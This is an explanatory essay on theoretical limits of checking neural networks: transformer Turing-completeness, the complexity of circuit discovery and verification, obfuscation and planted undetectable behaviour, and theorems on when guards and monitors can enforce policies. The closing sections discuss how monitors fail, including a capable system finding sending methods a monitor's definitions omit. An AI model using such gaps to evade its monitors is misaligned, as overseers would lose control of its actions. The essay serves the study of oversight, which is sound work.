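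But the counting argument is a weak explanation for BERT. A layer with 12 heads and 64 values per head can pass on 12 × 65 = 780 numbers instead of two. At 8 bits each, the argument would rule out exact comparison only for strings longer than 6,240 bits, and the sentence pairs in such tests contain much less information. Rounding errors in a network trained at higher precision seem a more likely cause, and Chakrabarti and colleagues themselves cite work that attributes the problem to occasional very large activations.

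### Is a transformer with fixed precision Turing-complete?

Two recent theorems give different answers, and both can be true because they allow different things to change as the input gets longer. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision can simulate any Turing machine. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single fixed transformer with finite precision is not Turing-complete.

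Li and Wang's transformer simulates a Post machine, a 1936 model of computation that stores its data in a queue. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front and adds one at the back. It can store a Turing machine's tape in the queue and cycle through the symbols repeatedly, so it is as powerful as a Turing machine.

The transformer uses its context window, the stretch of recent text it can attend to, as the queue. Each token records a symbol and the machine's state. To write the next token, the transformer looks up the symbol in the oldest token and the state in the newest one, and applies the machine's rule to them. Suppose the symbols in the window are 1, 0, 1, 1, the state is A, and the rule for reading 1 in state A is to write 0 and go to state B. The transformer writes the token (0, B), and the oldest token drops out of the window, leaving the symbols 0, 1, 1, 0. One layer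 with one attention head is enough for this.

The head has to find the oldest token, and it uses a position encoding made for this purpose. The encoding adds 2 to one coordinate of the oldest token, 1 to the same coordinate of the newest, and nothing to the rest. In a longer window the oldest token is farther away, so Li and Wang adjust the encoding by a formula and keep all the other parameters the same. They don't count the window's length as part of the model's size, although the number of bits needed to write it down grows as the window gets longer.

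The window must be as long as the queue. Li and Wang prove that a constant-size transformer with a window of length *s*(*n*) can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to *s*(*n*), where *s*(*n*) is at least *n*. The window therefore has to grow with the memory a computation needs but not with its running time, which improves on earlier proofs. However, the transformer may have to go through the whole queue for each step it simulates.

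For any fixed window, this transformer is a finite automaton, because the window has only finitely many possible contents. No single window is long enough for every program that halts. A method for computing the necessary length from the program would solve the halting problem, because a program with limited memory must either halt or repeat an earlier state.

Qiao and colleagues keep the transformer completely fixed and let it attend to everything it has read and written. It uses rotary position encoding, which is common in language models and represents the distance between two tokens by rotating pairs of numbers, each pair at its own speed. At finite precision, these rotations repeat exactly. If every number has two decimal places, π becomes 3.14 and a full turn becomes 6.28. A pair that rotates by 1 radian per token makes exactly 25 turns in 157 tokens, and then its encoding repeats.

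Their example of a task that such a transformer can't do is arithmetic. Consider the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, which all have different answers. The proof compares a very long sum with one that is shorter by a whole number of repetitions of the position encoding:

1. Each extra token in the longer sum has a huge number of counterparts earlier in the text, with the same activations and the same position encoding. With *q* decimal places, there are more than 10^(2*q*) of them.
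2. If the head gives these counterparts an unnormalised weight of zero, it gives the extra tokens zero as well, and they have no effect.
3. Otherwise, each counterpart has an unnormalised weight of at least 10^(−*q*), so together they exceed 10^*q*, the largest number available. The total counts as infinite, and dividing by it turns every weight into zero.

In either case, the head's output is the same for both sums. The same reasoning applies to every layer and every token the transformer writes, so the transformer gives both sums the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them.

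The third step depends on how the paper defines overflow. In a real 16-bit format, the total would often stop growing before it overflowed, just as a counter does, so the proof doesn't apply unchanged to real hardware. The proof also needs extreme lengths, roughly 1.57 million more terms for each layer with only two decimal places and a repetition every 157 tokens. It shows that failure is unavoidable at some length, but not at what length a particular model will start to fail.

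Qiao and colleagues also consider transformers with unlimited precision. If a network has *L* layers and the input has *n* tokens, changing one token before the last can change the output scores by at most a constant times (ln *n*)^(*L*−1)/*n*. This limit approaches zero as the input grows, but changing a single digit can change the answer to a calculation at any length. So no such transformer can do arithmetic on every input while keeping a fixed margin between the scores of the best next token and the runner-up. The result fits Barbero and colleagues' finding that the last-position states of long sequences can become almost identical. For deep networks, however, the bound is too loose to matter in practice. With 32 layers, (ln *n*)^31/*n* stays above 1 until the input reaches about 10^68 tokens. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision is Turing-complete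 if no margin is required.

### Memory outside the network

The same paper proves that an agent built from finite-precision transformers is Turing-complete. The agent has a memory that can hold text of any length, and it works in a loop. A decision module reads the memory and determines whether to stop. If the agent continues, a simple program passes the relevant material to an execution module, which works out the next step. Another program then writes the result to the memory. Both modules are transformers, and one transformer with suitable prompts can do both jobs. Each pass through the loop carries out one step of the simulated Turing machine.

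The table sets out the differences between the three results.

| | Li and Wang's transformer | Qiao and colleagues' transformer | Qiao and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | As long as the computation's memory; the oldest token drops out | Everything read and written so far | The current contents of the memory |
| Finding stored symbols | A position encoding marks the oldest token and changes with the window's length | A fixed rotary encoding that repeats | Programs outside the transformers help to select and replace text |
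| Where memory is | In the context window | In the text, which the model can't edit | In an external store that the agent can edit |
| Attention | Hard | Soft | Soft |
| Result | Any computation that fits in the window | Fails on arithmetic with long enough inputs | Any computation |

Qiao and colleagues' single transformer has enough memory because it can write unlimited text, but it has no reliable way to find a particular place in that text. Li and Wang provide one by adjusting the position encoding, and the agent gets help from outside programs.

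Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, generalise this by keeping the transformer, its precision and its window fixed, and varying only the context manager, their term for the program that decides what goes into the window. If the context manager replaces the contents with a short summary whenever the window is full, the system's entire memory has to fit in the window, so the system is a finite automaton and can't compare two strings of arbitrary length.

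Suppose the context manager instead keeps the whole text in a queue outside the model and shows the transformer only the front. At each step, the manager removes one token from the front and adds the model's new token to the back. This system can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to the input's length, even if the window has only two tokens. If the transformer can read and write an unlimited external memory, the system becomes Turing-complete.

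Cui and colleagues point out that many published claims that transformers are Turing-complete apply to a family of models, in which longer inputs are handled by models with a longer window or higher precision. They include Li and Wang's theorem in this group. Such theorems show what resources a computation needs, but deployed models have a fixed window and precision.

Qiao and colleagues compared single models with agents on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. The single model had to answer in one response but could write out its reasoning. In the agent, a model chose the next operation and calculated the result, and a program put the result back into the expression. At 30 operations, the agent was more accurate by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. Over all expressions, GLM-4.5-Air scored 72.9% alone and 83.4% as an agent. It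 made fewer mathematical errors as an agent (126 instead of 341) but more often gave truncated or badly formatted output (90 times instead of 11).

The experiment shows that working in small steps with an external record makes these models more reliable. The expressions are far shorter than those on which the proof predicts failure, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem.

Agents also make it harder to tell which component performs a computation. Cui and colleagues note that if the context manager can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete no matter what the transformer does. Similarly, in the example of the chess-playing waterfall, the encoding and decoding perform all the computation. Qiao and colleagues limit the problem by requiring programs that run in linear time and don't depend on the task. In their experiment, the programs only copied and replaced text, so the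 models must have chosen the operations and done the arithmetic.

The activations from a single call to such an agent's model may show little more than one application of a rule, and the intermediate results are in the memory. To find out whether the agent has factored a number, an investigator therefore needs the record of what it wrote to memory and the code of the programs around the model. That record omits whatever the model works out within a call. Researchers call the longest chain of such hidden steps opaque serial depth.

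## If a real network is finite, can it be checked exactly?

A real network can, in principle, be checked exactly. It has fixed precision and a maximum input length, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it, and someone could run it on every possible input and record the results. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. For many questions about networks, complexity theorists have strong evidence that no method is efficient in every case.

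### Running every input

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum input of 1,024 tokens, so it has 50,257^1,024 full-length inputs, or about 10^4,814. If every atom in the observable universe (roughly 10^80) ran the model 10^20 times a second for 10^18 seconds, more than twice the age of the universe, together they would process about 10^118 inputs.

Given unlimited time, the same search would answer questions about the model's internals, such as whether a given layer ever holds the prime factors of a number in the prompt. It would not work for an agent with unlimited external memory, but any real memory is finite.

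A proof can cover many inputs without testing each one. For example, if one token's highest possible score is below another's lowest possible score, the model will never rank the first token top. Whether exact checking is practical depends on how often such shortcuts exist and how hard they are to find.

### Hard questions and harder ones

Suppose we ask whether any input makes a network output "yes". Such an input may be hard to find, but running the network on it once proves that it exists. NP is the class of yes/no questions like this, where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A question is NP-complete if it is in NP and a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every other question in NP. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether some setting of the variables makes a logical formula true. Nobody has found a polynomial-time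 method for any NP-complete problem, and most theorists believe none exists, but this is unproven.

The opposite question, whether the network outputs "no" on every input, belongs to coNP, the class of problems where a negative answer has a short proof. Checking whether ten given neurons reproduce the network's output on every input is also a coNP question. Whether any such set of ten exists is a question of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Another class, #P, covers questions about how many solutions there are.

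These classes describe how the work grows as networks get larger. They don't give the cost of checking one particular network.

### The price of an explanation

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses these classes to compare three kinds of model that take bits as input. A perceptron outputs "yes" if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. A free binary decision diagram is a flowchart that tests one input bit at a time and never tests the same bit twice on a path. The third kind is a multilayer network with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

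| Question about one decision | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* bits change the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular bits settle the output, whatever the others are? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most *k* bits that settles the output? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
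| With some bits fixed, how many inputs give "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The perceptron shows why some of these questions are easy. Suppose it outputs "yes" when 5*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ + 2*x*₃ is at least 4, and the input is 1, 1, 1, so the sum is 10. We can find the smallest change that gives "no" by flipping the bits with the largest effect first. Flipping *x*₁ lowers the sum to 5, and flipping *x*₂ as well lowers it to 2, so the smallest change is two bits. We also know that *x*₁ = 1 guarantees a "yes" whatever the other bits are, because the sum is then at least 5. No such ranking works in a multilayer network, because flipping one bit can reverse the effect of flipping another.

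Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another on a given question if answering that question for the first class has lower computational complexity. By this measure, decision diagrams are more interpretable than multilayer networks on every question in the table. Between diagrams and perceptrons, each is more interpretable on one question. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that this is what people ordinarily mean by "interpretable". For example, a perceptron with a million inputs would be easy to query but hard for a person to understand.

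Even small, shallow models can be intractable to explain. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, found that combining just two linear models makes all the explanations they studied hard to compute. For example, one model might check that a weighted sum is at least 1,000 and the other that it is at most 1,000. An input passes both checks only if its sum is exactly 1,000, and deciding whether any numbers on a list add up to an exact total is an NP-complete problem.

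A few decision trees are much easier to check. Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations of leaves, and each combination has one output. A hundred such trees could have 10^200 combinations.

### Finding the neurons that matter

In interpretability research, a circuit usually means a small part of a network that is responsible for some behaviour, not a Boolean circuit of the kind that defines AC0 and TC0. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer networks. A circuit is sufficient if it produces the network's output without the other neurons.

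| Task | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most *u* neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most *u* neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most *k* neurons whose activations, copied from another run, also transfer its output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Count the sufficient circuits of limited size | #P-complete | #P-hard |
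| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron that it can't do without | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Polynomial time | Open |

The first three tasks remain hard even when the network is shallow or the circuit sought is small. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of approximation for these tasks, including finding a circuit whose size is always within a fixed distance of the smallest.

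The last task in the table is easy because a tool can run the network on all the examples and compare activations. The task above it is easy because a tool can use binary search. If the tool removed the neurons one at a time, in any order, some single removal would break the circuit, since the whole network gives the right output and the empty one (we may assume) doesn't. To find such a removal without trying every step, the tool tests the network with half the neurons removed, then repeats the process on whichever half of the sequence must contain a break. This takes about 20 tests for a million neurons.

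Adolfi and colleagues call the result quasi-minimal. It contains one neuron that is certainly necessary, but it may also contain thousands that aren't. They suggest that popular automated methods, which go through the components one by one and remove each if doing so barely changes the output, do well at finding such circuits. That would explain why the circuits these methods find often include unnecessary parts, and why circuits that match a network on test data can fail on other inputs.

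### Verifying ReLU networks and transformers

Researchers who verify networks usually ask about robustness, for example whether any small change to an image can change how the network classifies it. When inputs are bits, this is Barceló and colleagues' question of whether changing at most *k* bits can change the classification, which is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks with continuous inputs is also NP-complete.

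ReLUs make exact checking difficult. Each one either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. If the on/off state of every ReLU were fixed, the network would be linear, and standard methods could solve the problem quickly. But 20 ReLUs have about a million on/off patterns, and 300 have about 10^90. Verifiers can avoid checking every pattern because most ReLUs can't switch within a small region of inputs. They calculate upper and lower bounds on every activation and consider the on and off cases separately only for ReLUs that the bounds leave undecided.

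In general, transformers are at least as hard to check as ReLU networks. An idealised transformer can use attention to collect *n* input bits at one position and then run a ReLU network on them in its later layers, so a method that could efficiently check every such transformer could also efficiently check every ReLU network. Real transformers also use softmax, which is not piecewise linear, so even fixing the on/off pattern doesn't make the problem linear.

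### Are real networks worst cases?

All these results are about the hardest networks in a class, and a trained network may be much easier to check. SAT is NP-complete, but modern solvers handle many large formulas that come up in engineering. Adolfi and colleagues propose converting the NP-complete circuit problems into SAT to use these solvers.

They still defend worst-case analysis because we don't yet know which assumptions about trained networks would be safe. They also argue that the evidence so far doesn't suggest that real networks are easy cases, because current methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or inconsistent with one another. This is weak evidence of hardness, since a method can fail on an easy problem if it optimises the wrong quantity or tests on too few inputs.

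It is easy to build a network that is hard to check exactly. For two bits, max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) computes AND and 1 − *x* computes NOT, so a ReLU network can carry out any Boolean circuit, including one that multiplies. Someone could build a network that takes two numbers greater than 1 and outputs "yes" only if their product is 3,233. The inputs that produce "yes" are 53 and 61, in either order. If a 600-digit product of two primes replaced 3,233, a tool that found an input that produces "yes" would have factored that product. The network would still be small, and anyone could read the 600-digit number from its weights. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but the designers of a tool meant to catch deliberate concealment can't assume that nobody will build one.

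### Circuits with a certificate

Verifiers can already check small networks precisely enough to be useful. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier to find circuits that provably match a network throughout a continuous region of inputs, which no amount of sampling can establish.

To check a candidate circuit, researchers copy it, fix everything outside it at constant values such as zero, and join the copy to the full network so that both receive the same input. A verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance for any input within a small distance of the given images. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still matches the full network within that tolerance.

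The tests used image classifiers like those in verification competitions. For handwritten digits the components were single neurons, and for the other datasets they were convolutional filters, which detect the same pattern everywhere in an image. The table compares the certified circuits with those the same search found when it checked only sampled inputs.

| Images | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Sampled circuits that match throughout the region | Time per certified circuit |
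|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits match throughout the region, by construction. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so most of the sampled circuits failed because they lacked a few components. But the sampled search took less than a second.

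Holding the rest of the network at zero is somewhat arbitrary, since those activations may never all be zero at once. Hadad and colleagues therefore also certify circuits while the other activations take any values that inputs in the region can produce. Of the circuits found by fixing the other activations at zero or at their averages, 33% to 63% passed this test, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits were about the same size.

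A certificate covers the neighbourhood of particular images, and it guarantees only that the circuit's output stays close to the network's. It doesn't explain what the circuit does, and it doesn't guarantee that the circuit is the only one. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with six components, whose outputs it combines with exclusive-or (1 if an odd number of them are 1):

*v*₁ = *x*₂, *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁, *v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, *v*₆ = 0.

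The output is always *x*₂. The circuit {*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃} gives this output but isn't minimal, because *v*₂ and *v*₃ cancel each other and *v*₁ is enough by itself. It still looks minimal, because removing any single component makes it fail. The circuit {*v*₂, *v*₄} computes *x*₂ in a different way, and no smaller part of it works.

Removing components one at a time can therefore stop too soon. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if a matching circuit always still matches after components are added, and they give conditions on the certified regions that guarantee this property. They also calculate a lower bound on the size of any matching circuit. In some runs the circuit they found was that size, which proves that no smaller one exists.

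They acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. The method will scale only as far as the verifiers do.

### Does reading the weights beat running the network?

Many safety questions don't need an exact answer. It may be enough to estimate how often a network does something, and people usually do that by running it on random inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that a calculation from the weights can be more efficient. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical ways to explain what networks do.

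Suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 3 and 4, and its two inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The weighted sum is then also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. When a ReLU is applied to such a sum, the mean output is the sum's standard deviation divided by √(2π), so this neuron's average output is 5/2.507 ≈ 1.99. The formula gives this immediately, while an average over 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.3.

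In later layers the activations are no longer normally distributed, so one formula isn't enough. The method, cumulant propagation, describes the activations at each layer by their means, their covariances and a limited number of higher-order terms that measure how far they are from normal. It calculates each layer's terms from those of the layer before. Tracking more terms takes more computation but usually gives a better estimate.

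Wu and colleagues prove that for networks of fixed depth with random weights and polynomial activation functions, the method can reach a given small error with fewer operations than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. They also compared the two experimentally on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, using the same number of operations for each. The method's squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and in the current implementation, steps that account for few of the operations take most of the time.

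Cumulant propagation is most useful for rare events. An event that happens once in 570,000 inputs will probably not appear in a sample of 5,695. With about as many operations as that sampling takes, the method estimated probabilities that low with a relative error under 30%.

So reading the weights can work better than running the network, but these networks were untrained. The theorem averages over random weights, and training makes weights far from random. Perhaps for this reason, when Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, this method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They conjecture that a calculation of this kind can match any estimation procedure if it is also given a record of how training produced the weights. It is still an open question whether reading the weights can work better than running the network when the network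 is trained.

### What code has to reveal and what it can hide

Cryptographers have studied a more adversarial version of the problem, in which someone rewrites a program to make it as hard to understand as possible. Ideally, having the rewritten code would be no more useful than seeing its outputs on inputs of your choice. Barak and colleagues showed in 2001 that this is impossible for some functions.

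Program C contains two long random passwords, *a* and *b*. It returns *b* if its input is *a*, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes the text of any program, runs it on *a* for a limited time, and returns 1 if the result is *b*. Someone who can only send queries to C and D has almost no chance of guessing *a*, so they can't distinguish C from a program that always returns 0. But someone with C's code can give it to D, which returns 1. Scrambling the code doesn't prevent this, because D only has to run it.

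Someone who has the code can therefore learn more from it than from any practical number of queries, even without understanding it. But the example is contrived, and it doesn't show that an ordinary program's code reveals anything useful about how the program works.

A weaker kind of concealment does seem possible. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing what it computes. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell which of them a rewritten version came from. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, notes that most cryptographers believe such obfuscators exist. It describes them as hiding everything except a program's inputs and outputs. The formal guarantee has to be weaker than that, because any working code for C gives away the extra fact that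 D reveals.

This weaker guarantee is still enough to prevent an efficient tool from reliably identifying which algorithm a program uses. For example, one program could factor any number up to a million by trial division, while another looks up the factors in a table. If someone adds unused code to the shorter program until both are the same size, then obfuscates both, no efficient tool could reliably tell which one uses trial division, even with the full code of both. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant behaviour that no efficient test will detect, in some constructions even with access to the weights.

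We have no particular reason to expect ordinary training to obfuscate a network this thoroughly. But if such obfuscators exist, no inspection method is guaranteed to work on every set of weights. The Alignment Research Center researcher proposes watching the training process and recording each piece of structure as it forms, before anything can hide it.

### A bet that explanations exist

That plan assumes there is an explanation to record. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this assumption into a mathematical conjecture. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, most mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if nobody could find a proof.

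The conjecture is about reversible circuits, Boolean circuits that never send two different inputs to the same output, with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the probability of getting none would be about 10^−445.

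Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. One that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that there is always a reason, and that it is reasonably short. More exactly, there is an efficient checking program that receives a circuit and a piece of advice, and meets two conditions:

1. For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes the checker accept.
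2. For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The second condition allows the checker to make mistakes, which distinguishes the advice from a proof. Deciding whether a circuit has the property is coNP-hard, because any Boolean circuit can be converted into a reversible one that leaves its last *n* bits unchanged when the original outputs 1 and flips them when it outputs 0. The new circuit has the property exactly when the original never outputs 1. A checker that never accepted a circuit without the property would therefore give short proofs for everything in coNP, which most theorists think is impossible. The conjecture requires only evidence good enough to rule out nearly all random circuits.

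The choice of property also matters. An earlier version used the property of outputting 1 on every input, but a checker could handle most cases by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. In the current version, a random input ending in *n* zeros has only a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of exposing a circuit that lacks the property, so sampling quickly becomes impractical as *n* grows.

A trained network is also a kind of coincidence, because it predicts text far better than a network with random weights would. If the conjecture is true, it is more plausible that something about the weights explains this performance and that a computer can check the explanation. But the explanation needn't make sense to a person, and the conjecture doesn't imply that anyone can find it. An obfuscated program, for example, may have a short explanation that no efficient tool could recover from the code.

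The Alignment Research Center says it might change its research direction if the conjecture turned out to be false. It hasn't yet shown how to use such explanations on trained networks. The researcher who wrote the personal account says the center doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

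## Must a monitor be as powerful as the system it watches?

An operator who can't explain a network from its weights may still be able to keep it from doing harm. A guard accepts or blocks each finished output before anyone uses it, while a monitor watches the system run and can stop it. Neither has to match the system's computing power. The difficulty depends mainly on the rule being enforced. For example, a monitor with two states can stop an arbitrarily powerful program from sending messages after the program has read a file. But even if a system only copies random text, no computer can identify exactly which of its outputs are harmful programs.

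### When a perfect guard exists

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) models the system as a generator, a program that turns a prompt and a random seed into a finite text. A policy is a set of forbidden texts. A guard is a program that receives the prompt and the text, always finishes, and either blocks the text or passes it. It is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. A guard can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything, so only exactness is hard to achieve.

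The theorem applies to full generators, which can produce every finite text with some prompt and seed. An exact guard exists for a full generator if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can determine for every text whether the policy forbids it.

If there is such a program, it can serve as the guard. For the other direction, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether the policy forbids a text *w*. The guard only has to be right about texts that the prompt can actually produce, so we first need a suitable prompt:

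1. Run the generator on every combination of prompt and seed, in a fixed order, until it produces *w*. This search always ends because the generator is full.
2. Give the guard *w* together with the prompt that produced it. The guard blocks *w* exactly when the policy forbids it.

These two steps decide the policy, so if the policy is undecidable, no exact guard can exist. Every guard is then wrong about infinitely many texts, because if a guard were wrong about only finitely many, someone could add a list of corrections, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. A sound guard errs only by blocking permitted texts, so it must block infinitely many of them. Similarly, a permissive guard must pass infinitely many forbidden texts.

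Whether an exact guard exists does not depend on the generator's computing power. A program that ignores its prompt and returns its seed unchanged does very little computation, but it is full, so no guard, not even a large language model, can be exact for it if the policy is undecidable. If the policy is a list of banned phrases, a finite automaton is an exact guard for any generator.

Other decidable policies include a ban on texts that contain a prime factor of one particular 600-digit number, because the guard can divide the number by every smaller number in the text. Amer and colleagues show that the following policies are undecidable:

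- Forbid every false statement of arithmetic and no true one. (If the statements use addition but not multiplication, the policy is decidable.)
- Forbid every program that would perform a certain harmful action if someone ran it. This follows from a version of Rice's theorem for actions.
- Forbid every message that would lead an idealised reader to perform a harmful action. This reader carries out any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory, so the result doesn't apply to the persuasion of real people.

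### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about how many mistakes a guard makes, not how often it makes them. If outputs follow a probability distribution, some finite set of texts accounts for more than 99.9% of the probability. A guard that stores the right verdict for each of these texts and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted output less than once in 1,000 times. Such a guard exists for every policy, but its table of verdicts might be far too large to store. If the policy is undecidable, no single method can fill in every such table.

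A low average error offers little protection if someone is looking for the guard's mistakes. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker who gets a forbidden output past the guard half the time and causes at least $1 million of damage with each success. The expected loss is then at least $500 per request, however rarely the guard fails in ordinary use.

Real language models stop at a length limit, so none of them is Turing-complete. A table listing the correct verdict for every possible case would be an exact guard for such a model. But if the policy is undecidable, no program can produce the right table for every length limit, because that program would decide the policy. Under cryptographic assumptions, there can also be cases where an exact guard exists but no efficient one does.

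Amer and colleagues also prove that, if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no program can always tell from a guard's code whether the guard is sound. For any program *p*, consider a guard that passes a text only if *p* halts within as many steps as the text has characters. If *p* never halts, the guard blocks everything and is sound. If *p* halts, the guard passes all sufficiently long texts, and some of those are forbidden. A program that could always tell whether a guard is sound could therefore solve the halting problem. We can still prove that particular guards are sound, including the one that blocks everything.

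This technical report is a preprint, and it acknowledges that several of its results are close to known ones. The main theorem closely resembles a 2006 result about checking programs before they run. The proofs are short enough for a reader to check, so the lack of peer review matters less than it would for an experiment.

### Stopping actions instead of judging programs

The matching theorem for monitors applies to sequences of actions, such as commands to a device or calls to an operating system. The policy is a set of forbidden sequences, and every continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden. Before each action, the monitor receives the sequence so far and the proposed next action, then either allows the action or stops the system.

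An exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences is decidable. We can run an exact monitor on each action of a sequence in turn to find out whether it allows the whole sequence. It allows exactly the permitted sequences, so this procedure decides the policy. Conversely, a program that decides the policy can serve as the monitor. If the policy is undecidable, every monitor that stops all forbidden sequences also cuts off infinitely many permitted ones, and every monitor that allows all permitted sequences also allows infinitely many forbidden ones. Like the guard theorem, this result sets no lower limit on the average error.

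The theorems have the same form, but the monitor's task can be much easier. Suppose a program must never transfer money. A guard has to read the program and determine whether it will ever do so, which is undecidable. A monitor can simply stop the program when it is about to transfer money. It only has to check each proposed action against a list, so it needs no memory and no information about how the program works. It still enforces the policy exactly, even if the program can carry out any computation a Turing machine can.

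This simple monitor works only if the list names every harmful action and the monitor can observe and stop each one. It doesn't help if the harm lies in the content of an ordinary action. For example, a program might write a file that contains a second, harmful program. To block only harmful programs, the monitor would have to judge the file's contents, which is the guard's problem again. But if the monitor also watches whatever runs the file, it can wait for the second program's actions.

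### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Computer security researchers studied monitors long before language models. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. One example is the rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state that means "no file read yet" and moves to a second state when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it.

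Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" never happens. Whether a run breaks such a rule depends only on that run. Any violation occurs after a finite number of steps, and nothing later in the run can undo it.

Two common security requirements don't meet these conditions. The first is that a program must not leak information. Whether a message reveals a password depends on whether a different password would have changed the message, and a monitor observes only one run. Researchers test for this kind of dependence in a neural network by swapping activations between runs. The second is that nobody should wait forever for a resource. At any point, the wait might still end, so the monitor never observes a definite violation.

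A limit on the wait can turn the second requirement into a safety property. If the limit is 1,000 execution steps, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before step 1,001. But stopping the program can't enforce a limit of ten seconds, because time passes even when the program has stopped.

Schneider also assumes that the program can't tamper with the monitor and that the monitor's definitions are complete. The definition of "send" has to cover every method of sending a message, and there may be many, some of them obscure. A more capable system doesn't make the two-state rule harder to compute, but it may be better at finding a method that the definition omits.

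*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with static checks and program rewriters. A static check accepts or rejects a program before it runs. A rewriter changes the program before it runs so that it obeys the rule, while preserving the behavior of any program that already obeyed it.

| Rule for the program | Static check | Monitor | Rewriter |
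|---|---|---|---|
| It stops within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It never writes to the disk's boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| It behaves as if a certain secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| It halts on at least one input | No | No | No |

The last "No" assumes that a rewriter has to preserve which inputs the program halts on.

Static checks can enforce exactly the decidable rules. Monitors can also enforce some rules where a computer can confirm every violation in finite time but can't always confirm compliance. One example is the rule against writing to the boot sector. A program that breaks this rule will eventually try to write there, but no general method can identify every program that never will.

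In the third row, the rewriter succeeds by removing the file's name from any directory listing the program requests. This stops a program from reacting to the file and changes nothing for a program that would have ignored it, so nobody has to find out which kind of program it is. An operator can therefore sometimes enforce a rule even if no tool can determine whether the original system breaks it.

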